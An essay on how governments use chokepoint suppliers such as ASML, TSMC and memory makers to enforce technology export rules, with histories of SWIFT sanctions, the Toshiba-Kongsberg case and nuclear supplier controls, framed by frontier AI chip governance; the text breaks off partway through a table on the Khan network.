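# Chokepoint suppliers as enforcers of international technology rules, from lithography to frontier AI

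## What a chokepoint firm is and how governments reach one

A chokepoint firm is a supplier of a necessary input that buyers cannot replace within several years. The best-known example is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The makers of the most advanced chips depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company sells. A firm's home state is the government that has legal power over it because the firm is based there. That government can decide which countries get a technology by deciding where one company may ship. A control regime is the set of rules on who may receive a technology, whether one country writes them or many. Leakage is the goods, parts, services or know-how that reach barred users anyway.

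Training a frontier AI model, one at the leading edge of capability, takes thousands of specialised chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that these chips are easier to govern than the data and algorithms used with them. Inspectors can find and count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. If governments ever agree on safety limits for frontier AI, the chip suppliers are an obvious place to enforce those limits. So far, though, export controls on chips have served to hold back a rival. A safety agreement would also have to bind the suppliers' own governments, and a company would find it much harder to enforce limits on a government it answers to.

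### Tests for a chokepoint firm

Market share is easy to look up but also easy to get wrong, because it depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research, which tracks electronics markets, put the South Korean company SK Hynix at 25% of the market for DRAM, the working memory in computers, in the second quarter of 2026. Its share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI chips need, was 50%. The Chinese maker CXMT had 10% of the DRAM market, up from 4% a year earlier, but no measurable share of HBM, which was split between SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. An official who looked only at the DRAM market would conclude that Chinese AI firms were well on their way to having a domestic substitute for foreign memory.

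A supplier with a large market share is a chokepoint if a refused buyer would need a long time to find or build a substitute. SK Hynix is a weaker chokepoint by this test. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 its share of HBM fell from 64% to 50% while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, so a buyer it refused could, at least in principle, go elsewhere. The three memory makers are a chokepoint if they act together, but each is a weaker one alone. In practice, switching suppliers would still mean waiting, because all three were effectively sold out in the spring of 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines, but even they have to wait for a factory to be built.

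Software can be just as slow to replace. A chip design passes through a chain of programs over 12 to 24 months (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, *EDA Market Primer*, 2026), and a team that replaces one program must rerun every later step. Chip factories also dictate which checking programs their customers use. The leading vendors keep more than 95% of their customers from year to year, and most evaluations of a competitor's product end with the customer accepting a discount from its existing supplier.

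Some products also tie the buyer to the seller after delivery. ASML (2026) reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, of which €8.2 billion came from what it calls installed base management. As heise online's *Lithography systems* explains, that category covers maintenance and upgrades, including upgrades that make existing machines expose wafers faster. The figure is only rough evidence of dependence, because a factory needs the repairs but could skip the improvements. Still, a quarter of ASML's revenue comes from machines it has already sold, which means its engineers keep going back, and a government can forbid those visits. Suppliers of design software have even more control after the sale, since most customers now rent the software and lose access when they stop paying. Memory suppliers have almost no such control. SK Hynix has no further role once it has sold a memory stack and someone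 has sealed it into a finished chip, so it can exercise control only at the sale.

The last test is legal reach, meaning whether a government has a law it can apply to the firm, its parts, its tools or its staff. Without one, the government cannot use the firm to enforce its rules, even if the firm has no competitors and its customers are captive.

### Weaponized interdependence and the SWIFT network

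*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of how states exploit such positions. It argues that economic networks tend to grow lopsided, whereas earlier writers had mostly expected global trade to spread power because everyone would come to depend on everyone else. Newcomers join where most others already are, because a service is worth more with more users and because central firms learn faster than those at the edge. Most traffic therefore ends up passing through a few hubs. Leaving a hub is hard for any single user, since a rival is of little use until many others have moved too.

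Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can use it against an adversary in two ways. The state can shut the adversary out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Or it can leave the adversary connected and read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one watcher could observe everyone. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as an actor using its position in an embedded network to gain bargaining advantage.

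A state can use a hub's position only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give it orders. Farrell and Newman use the internet as an example. The United States could use American internet companies for surveillance by requiring them to hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off. Where the hubs lie in more than one jurisdiction, the governments concerned may have to act together.

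Their main example of both effects is SWIFT, a cooperative of banks headquartered near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it carried messages like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena SWIFT's data. SWIFT could not easily resist, because it kept a duplicate of its records in a data centre in Virginia. For years afterwards the Treasury secretly used those records to trace terrorist finance.

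Governments later got SWIFT to deny service to Iranian banks. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT in 2010. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned messaging services to the institutions it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnection became a leading Iranian demand in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 deal granted it.

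Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could have managed this alone. EU decision-making was too fragmented, and Washington would have struggled against united European opposition because SWIFT is based in Europe. The events of 2018 fit that reading less well. The United States left the nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The EU objected, but SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions anyway, saying publicly that it did so for the stability of the financial system. An outside power that can make a serious enough threat can apparently override a firm's home jurisdiction, but doing so can encourage others to seek alternatives. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, responded by discussing separate European payment channels that Washington could not so easily reach.

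The theory applies only partly to chip suppliers. SWIFT is hard to leave because everybody uses it, so a large enough group of banks could in principle agree to move. Chipmakers could not leave ASML simply by agreeing to, because its machines are extraordinarily difficult to build. A toolmaker also learns less than SWIFT, whose records show who paid whom. It knows which factories hold its machines, but this does not tell it who ends up using the chips.

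### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres. To design one, engineers first write a description of what the circuit should do. Software then turns the description into standard building blocks, places billions of transistors, routes the wires between them and checks the result against the factory's rules. Kundojjala and colleagues report that the 3-nanometre generation of manufacturing has more than 25,000 of these rules. Nobody can do this work by hand, and three companies supply nearly all of the software.

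The chip designer uses these tools but usually owns no factory. Nvidia leads, and Epoch AI finds that Google and Amazon account for much of the remaining computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own processors, called TPUs, had the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. In China, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Design is thus the step where a wealthy buyer has the most alternatives, although the American ones all depend on the same factory.

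That factory belongs to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints the finest layers with EUV machines, which only ASML supplies, according to Tom's Hardware. For less demanding layers and older chips, factories use immersion DUV lithography, which shines deep ultraviolet light through water. ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon both sell those machines. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures include many simple chips. For advanced chips, the kind used for AI, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share at about 90%.

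Intel and Samsung can also make such chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. One was a laptop processor and the other a phone chip, so neither has yet given AI companies a second source at scale. Still, they suggest the time needed to replace TSMC could shrink.

TSMC also joins the finished processor to its memory, using a process called CoWoS. This sets the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it roughly eight weeks before.

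| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Home state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | over 85% together | United States; Siemens EDA has a German parent | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Chip design | Nvidia | over 60% of AI computing capacity | United States | Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands | Tom's Hardware |
| Advanced foundry work | TSMC | about 90% | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
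| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% (rounded) | South Korea for the first two, United States for Micron | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | no estimate; leading AI chips rely on its process | Taiwan | Epoch AI |

A supplier can be a chokepoint even when its product is not in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. Packaging and memory limited production. The packaging shortage then eased as TSMC added capacity, but this did not reduce TSMC's power over its customers. Processor silicon was comparatively easy to get, since an AI company could outbid a phone maker for it. Yet nearly all of it came from TSMC, and a refusal to supply it would have stopped all four designers at once.

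No single country contains the whole supply chain. An American official who wants to stop a sale by ASML or TSMC must either persuade the Dutch or Taiwanese government to block it, or find some American element in the product.

### The legal levers

The simplest way for a government to control a chokepoint firm is to require export licences in the firm's home state. The government publishes a list of controlled goods, and the firm needs a licence to send a listed item to a given buyer abroad. Japan, for instance, added immersion lithography equipment to its control list for all destinations in July 2023, according to a footnote in *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs American export controls. A home-state licence binds the firm directly and raises no dispute over jurisdiction. However, the home state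 must be willing to impose the requirement even though it is usually the country that loses the sale.

US law can reach foreign firms in several ways. All of them depend on whether an item or activity is "subject to" the US export regulations. If neither is, the firm has no obligations under those regulations, as BIS's *Part 734* states.

The de minimis rule extends US licensing to foreign goods whose share of controlled US content exceeds a set percentage. For most destinations the threshold is 25%, and for a few heavily sanctioned ones it is 10%. The sum is a simple division:

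US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished item

If a European firm sells a machine for €50 million and it contains €10 million of controlled American parts, the US share is 20%. A 25% rule would not cover the machine, so the firm would need no American licence. A 0% rule would cover it, even if it contained only one controlled part worth a few hundred euros. BIS sets no minimum for certain items, including some powerful foreign-made computers that contain controlled American semiconductors, and it later applied a 0% rule to some lithography machines.

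Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part generally counts as controlled only if it would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the finished product's destination, and it counts at fair market value. If €6 million of the €10 million in American parts could go to the buyer's country without either, the controlled share would drop to 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. The same machine can therefore need a licence for one country but not for another. Washington can raise the percentage without changing the threshold by adding parts to its control list, and the seller can lower it by buying parts elsewhere. To meet a 10% threshold, the European firm in the example would have to halve its controlled American content from €10 million to €5 million. Under a 0% rule it would have to remove every controlled part, which may take years of redesign for a complex machine.

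The foreign direct product rule can extend US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or tools, even if they contain no American parts. A chip falls under the rule if it is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if the factory that made it relies on major equipment of that kind. The rule's potential reach is enormous, because every advanced chip goes through design software from the three companies in the table and foundries everywhere use American tools. In practice, each version of the rule covers only particular products and particular destinations or buyers. The United States used one version against the Chinese company Huawei.

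The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. It works together with the content rule. According to CISA's *De minimis Regulation*, foreign-made products above the set percentage can need a licence when the buyer is on the list. Listed companies may try to avoid the restrictions by buying under other names. In September 2025 BIS wrote a rule to extend listings automatically to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary that is not on the list does not automatically inherit its parent's restrictions.

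American law can also reach a foreign company through its American staff. Since October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production at certain Chinese factories. Support includes installing and servicing equipment, even if the equipment is wholly foreign. The restriction works quickly against a company with many American field staff, but its effect fades if the company can train others to replace them.

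The newest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, goes further from the physical product. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also adds licence requirements for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned users. Finally, it narrows the ways chip factories can show that an unapproved designer's chip falls outside the controls.

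The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the multilateral version of the home-state list. Its 42 member states agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Each member then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, so the arrangement itself cannot stop a sale. China is not a member, nor is Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced factories. The arrangement adds items by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can keep a technology off the list. When a few supplier states want to control a new machine quickly, they therefore have good reason to add it to their national lists without waiting for the other members, as Japan did in 2023.

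## Machine tools for Soviet submarines: the Toshiba and Kongsberg case

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the stricter Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which Western countries agreed from 1949 to 1994 which goods to keep from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom's most notorious failure involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway, which sold machinery for cutting ships' propellers to a Leningrad shipyard. Japan and Norway had promised to stop such sales, but at first neither found anything wrong with this one.

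### How CoCom worked

CoCom had 15 members in 1984: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven countries of Western Europe. Membership peaked at 17, according to The Insider. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement", because no treaty bound the members. They met in Paris and kept three unpublished lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons and dual-use goods. Members had to vote unanimously to change a list or to grant the exception a member needed to sell one of the more sensitive listed items to the Soviet bloc.

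On paper, every member could veto any other member's sensitive exports. In practice, each government decided for itself whether a sale had to go to the committee, issued its own licences, and relied on its own customs officers and police for enforcement. CoCom had no inspectors and could not impose penalties. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen and ran on roughly $500,000 a year.

A dispute in 1976 showed how this could penalize a company whose government asked for permission. Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington agreed, because a French supplier already sold comparable presses there, and put the case to CoCom. CoCom refused because France had never admitted to its own sales, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

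The embargo also cost some members more than others. According to figures Wrubel cites from the early 1980s, trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports, compared with 2 to 6% of total trade for the larger European countries. Many European engineers and businesspeople suspected that the rules existed mainly to protect American industry.

### The sale

Navies find submarines mostly by listening for them, and a propeller makes noise when bubbles form and collapse around its blades. Carefully shaped blades are quieter. A factory makes a propeller by casting it roughly and then milling away the surplus metal. A milling machine that moves along many axes at once can cut complicated curves accurately. CoCom's rules let members freely sell controllers that coordinated two axes, and governments commonly licensed the sale of three-axis ones.

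*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, gives the fullest account of the case. In autumn 1979 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of large computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation, Toshiba Machine, which agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, moved along nine axes at once and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg, a state-owned arms maker, which signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

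Both companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler, permitted equipment for civilian use. They delivered the real machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984. Without Kongsberg, Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million, again under a false description. All four were running by late 1984, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

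Neither country's customs service could tell whether a machine matched its paperwork. In practice, Norway's trade ministry left exporters to check themselves, and Wicken thinks it placed particular trust in a large state company. In Japan, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had sole power over licences. It had already allowed the $48.6 million sale of a floating dock to the Soviet Union, despite a warning from Japan's Defence Agency that the dock could have military uses.

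Kongsberg had strong reasons to want the order. The division that made the controllers had rarely made a profit, nearly a third of its sales went to the Eastern bloc, and by 1981 it faced closure. The Norwegian government valued this trade too. Its trade minister attended the celebration when Kongsberg opened a sales company in Moscow in 1986.

Norwegian police later examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, and concluded that 112 broke CoCom's rules. That total overstates the damage, because many were three-axis controllers, for which Kongsberg could probably have got a licence if it had applied. Wicken counts 17 that gave Soviet industry something the rules were meant to withhold. Only four of those went to Toshiba's machines, while ten went to five-axis machines from a French company, Forest Line. Toshiba Machine was not a chokepoint firm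 in the strict sense, since the Soviet Union had another source for at least some of this equipment. Japan, Norway and France would all have had to enforce the rules to keep the equipment out.

### Discovery and denial

In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, wrote to CoCom describing the sale. He had reportedly lost his job and failed to get Toshiba to pay for his silence. King's College London also records a rival account, in which the US Defense Department noticed quieter submarines and inferred the sale from other evidence. Neither account credits the Japanese or Norwegian licensing authorities with discovering the sale. Toshiba's own staff also failed to stop it. An investigation that Toshiba Corporation later commissioned reported that whistle-blowers had been stifled and records burned, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

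The letter led to no investigation in either country for more than a year. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account in the agency's internal journal, gives the dates. The United States first presented its evidence to Japan in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December Fred Iklé, a senior Defense Department official, tried again with better intelligence. Japan rejected the complaint using information from Toshiba itself. American officials then raised the matter at a CoCom meeting in Paris in January 1987. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan denied the allegations again. Japan started to investigate only in April, after reports appeared in the American press, and admitted the violation between May and July.

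Norway moved faster, but its first check was no better. Trade officials reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications and saw no sign of a violation, because the applications were false. The police began searching the company's archives on 21 March and soon confirmed the American charge. Norway had heard such charges before, and defence minister Johan Jørgen Holst told the *Washington Post* that several of them had not held up.

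### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

By the summer of 1987, members of Congress were saying that the sale had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to make up the loss. King's College London found damage claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, so wide a range that probably no one had a reliable way to measure the harm.

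The main problem with the American claim is that Soviet submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s, long before Toshiba's first delivery in 1983. Researchers at Norway's defence research institute estimated that the noise fell by about half every three years. At that rate it would fall twentyfold in about 13 years, even without Toshiba's machines. The Oscar class, which Norway's chief of defence listed among the quieter new designs, appeared in 1981, two years before the delivery. By March 1988 American authorities had contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

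American officials also changed their minds about which machines the Soviet Union used for submarine propellers. Wrubel reports that they came to believe it used the smaller, five-axis machines for these and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the machines used for submarines began operating only in late 1984, and Kongsberg had no part in their sale.

There were other explanations for the quieter submarines. US Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame on John Walker, an American sailor whose spy ring had passed naval secrets to Moscow for 17 years. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had comparable French equipment, the Los Angeles Times reported in September 1987. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Norwegian police findings support the claim. The police found that between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg had supplied controllers for French five-axis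 milling machines, some of them for the same Baltic shipyard. Soviet factories used most of these machines to make propellers, propeller models and turbine blades.

The sale still did some harm. Norwegian and American experts appear to have agreed that Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, much as American yards still did. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The new machines would have let it replace noisy propellers sooner, which is why the Norwegian government considered the case serious. This is the most plausible estimate of the damage, but it rests on public sources because navies keep their noise measurements secret. The largest figures deserve less trust. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines.

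### Punishment at home

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year from 22 May 1987, a penalty that King's College London puts at over $100 million. It also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that had handled the export, from selling machine tools there for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, and so did the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation, although both denied knowing about the sale. In March 1988 a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives.

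Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office. Prosecuting anyone was harder, because breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law. Prosecutors could charge people only with giving the trade ministry false information. At first they charged one man, a British sales manager who had signed the application. Members of Congress were furious that nobody else faced charges.

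Both governments then strengthened their controls:

| Country | Measure | Before | After the scandal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Maximum prison term | 3 years | 5 years | Wrubel |
| Japan | Longest ban on a firm's trade | 1 year | 3 years | Wrubel |
| Japan | Licensing inspectors | 34 | 80 planned | Wrubel |
| Norway | Penalty for breaking CoCom rules | none | new law proposed | Wicken |
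| Norway | Time limit for prosecution | 2 years | 10 years proposed | Wrubel |
| Norway | Licensing officials | 6 | about 50% more planned | Wrubel |

The United States had 488 people in its export licensing office alone, while Norway's six could have done little more than read the forms. Some of the failure was therefore neglect, which money and staff could fix. But a staff shortage is less able to explain Japan's denials in 1986, because by then American officials had told Tokyo where to look.

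### What American pressure changed

Private complaints led to a police investigation in Norway but achieved almost nothing in Japan for a year. The Japanese government acted once the story was public and Congress was threatening Toshiba's US sales, which made up about a tenth of the group's total. Kongsberg was also vulnerable to American pressure because it hoped to sell its Penguin missile to the US Navy, and in July 1987 it lost its automatic licence to buy American high technology. Wicken argues that Norwegian police widened their inquiry partly to convince Washington that sanctions were unnecessary. The pressure therefore helped uncover dozens of violations that nobody had been looking for.

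Congress wanted to go further. Members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate approved a ban of two to five years on imports from both corporate groups. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and that allies would become less willing to work through CoCom. American companies that depended on Toshiba objected too, which shows that threatening a large supplier can lead a government's own industry to lobby against it. Apple, for example, had no other source for the printer in its desktop publishing system.

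In August 1987 the CIA told the administration that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied it. Its main argument against sanctions was that the parent company had known nothing of the illegal sales, and many people in the administration wanted to believe Toshiba. Officials pressed the CIA to revise its assessment. State Department officials who had earlier bypassed their own analysts to get intelligence to Tokyo faster now insisted that every analysis go through the whole intelligence community, knowing that this would slow it down. The CIA officer concludes that intelligence agencies will often have strong evidence of a violation that they cannot prove in court. An outside government may then decide that pursuing the violation is not worth a quarrel with an ally.

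The trade act that Congress passed in August 1988 was a compromise. An order signed on 27 December banned US imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years (Reagan Library, 1988). The parent companies faced no import ban and lost only their access to federal contracts (The American Presidency Project). Norway had already closed the trading company, so the import ban on it was largely symbolic.

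The act also requires the president to sanction future foreign violators for two to five years if their sales seriously harm the strategic balance, and the sanctions extend to parent companies and affiliates, according to GovInfo's *Export Administration Act of 1979* (2018). Congress has since considered a bill, the MATCH Act, that also threatens allied suppliers, in this case makers of chip equipment. Such threats work best on companies that need American customers or parts. Wrubel points out that a foreign firm with little American business could sell to the Soviet Union without much fear of sanctions.

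American companies also broke the rules. After Washington tightened enforcement in 1982, its agents uncovered 2,851 attempts to export high technology illegally in just over two years, worth $177 million in total. The United States policed those cases itself. If it had chosen not to, CoCom could not have penalised it, and neither Norway nor Japan had a market large enough to threaten American exporters in the same way.

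## Suppliers inside a treaty: nuclear exporters and makers of CFCs

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the countries it targeted had no say in its rules. Two later regimes tied supplier controls to treaties that buyers also signed. One governs nuclear exports, and the other ended almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. The nuclear rules mostly restrict the suppliers' customers, whereas the CFC rules cut the suppliers' own output first.

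### Supply in exchange for safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and in return may share in civil nuclear technology. Much of that technology can also be used to make weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, in which its inspectors check a country's records of nuclear material against what they find on site.

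Under Article III.2 of the treaty, members may not provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. Such a country must therefore accept inspections if it wants to buy a reactor. This works only if suppliers all apply the same terms, because otherwise a country that refuses inspections can look for a seller that doesn't require them.

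The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared". Fifteen supplier states, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle what the phrase meant. Their official history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), lists meeting the treaty obligation "on a basis of fair commercial competition" among their aims. They feared losing orders to less scrupulous sellers.

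The Zangger Committee published its list in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty has to promise not to use the goods for explosives, accept safeguards on them and on material produced with them, and re-export the goods only under the same terms. The committee's decisions have no legal force, so each member writes them into national law. Members also send one another confidential yearly reports on their exports. The committee now has 39 members, including China and Russia.

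The list left a large gap, because a country outside the treaty could run an imported reactor under inspection and an uninspected home-built plant next door. France, a major exporter, had also refused to sign the NPT and would not accept a committee whose authority came from that treaty.

### India's test and the suppliers' club

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, calling it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. The reactor had no IAEA safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the agency existed. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

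Kissinger chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with talks in London in 1975 among seven governments: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The Soviet Union, CoCom's main target, took part as a supplier with its own interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the two superpowers kept competition among suppliers from helping other states get the bomb, and that the conditions for doing so may now be eroding.

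The seven quickly agreed on a list of goods but not on what a buyer should accept in return. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear site in the buyer's country, not just the imported ones. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show how France blocked this. By September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven backed the idea and that two more would agree if France did. But France regarded the NPT as discriminatory, did not want its exports tied to a treaty it had rejected, and said it wanted to avoid a CoCom for nuclear technology.

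The guidelines that fifteen governments published in 1978 therefore left out full-scope safeguards. Buyers had to promise peaceful use and physically guard the material, and suppliers were supposed to show restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. The guidelines applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. One of Britain's stated aims in the talks was to keep the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state.

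By then the group had stopped meeting. It held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. Jimmy Carter, who became US president in 1977, was most concerned about plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and he set up a separate international study of them. France, which had already agreed to cancel the sale of such a plant to Pakistan, opposed further meetings of the suppliers, saying that developing countries would think the sellers were ganging up on them. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, told Stewart that the study had in effect put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

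Pakistan had meanwhile turned to uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. As early as 1976 Britain suspected that Pakistan was buying ordinary industrial equipment for this purpose. The trigger list did not cover such dual-use goods, and the suppliers' group soon became inactive, so Britain had to approach other governments one at a time. It contacted five countries that it believed made the equipment and six more that might. It did not approach the Soviet Union, partly because officials worried that Moscow would exploit the matter politically. A British trade official warned that controls would hurt ordinary exports.

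Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have produced joint controls on dual-use goods much sooner. That seems right, but the controls might still have come too late to stop Pakistan, which had working centrifuges for enriching uranium by 1978. The controls would have had to take effect within about two years of the first British suspicions. Even in 1991, when governments badly wanted a dual-use list, they took nine months to draft one.

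### Iraq and the dual-use list

Iraq changed the suppliers' minds. It had signed the NPT and accepted inspections, yet after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that no supplier list covered and used them to build equipment that the trigger list did cover. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group that drafted the new controls, later pointed out that suppliers had known about the problem before the war, and that the war mainly gave them the political support to act.

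By the summer of 1992, 27 countries had agreed on guidelines and a list for dual-use exports, the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The suppliers also made full-scope safeguards a condition for new sales of trigger-list goods. France had dropped its objection and joined the NPT that August. The condition for dual-use goods is lighter, since safeguards need to cover only the site or activity that will use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

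The 1992 rules also dealt with the old fear of losing sales. A government that refuses a licence for a dual-use item now notifies the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. The group now has 48 member governments, which still make their own licensing decisions. The group says they have refused few NPT parties and that nearly all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, so a country that accepts the treaty's terms can generally buy what it needs.

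Each dual-use good on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to a 2019 handbook on nuclear safeguards edited by James Doyle, which Sastry and colleagues cite for comparison with AI chips. One refusal therefore can't stop a buyer, and the regime depends on dozens of licensing offices doing their jobs. Far fewer firms make advanced chips, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as one reason for proposing a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III.

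Suppliers have also waived their own conditions. India never joined the NPT and has kept its weapons, but in 2008 the group agreed to let members sell to its civil nuclear sites. In return, India separated those sites from its military ones, placed the civil sites under safeguards and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The decision brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also showed other countries that an important enough customer could get nuclear supplies without signing the treaty.

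### The Khan network

The worst known leak came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1974 he gave Pakistan centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and the next year went home to run Pakistan's enrichment programme, which relied on European suppliers. He later used a similar network to sell to other countries. Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports that on 4 February 2004 he admitted on television that he had secretly supplied North Korea, Libya and Iran over two decades. Pakistan's president pardoned him soon afterwards.

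RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* and the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describe what the three customers received:

| Customer | Period | Known supplies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | late 1980s | centrifuge drawings and samples | RUSI |
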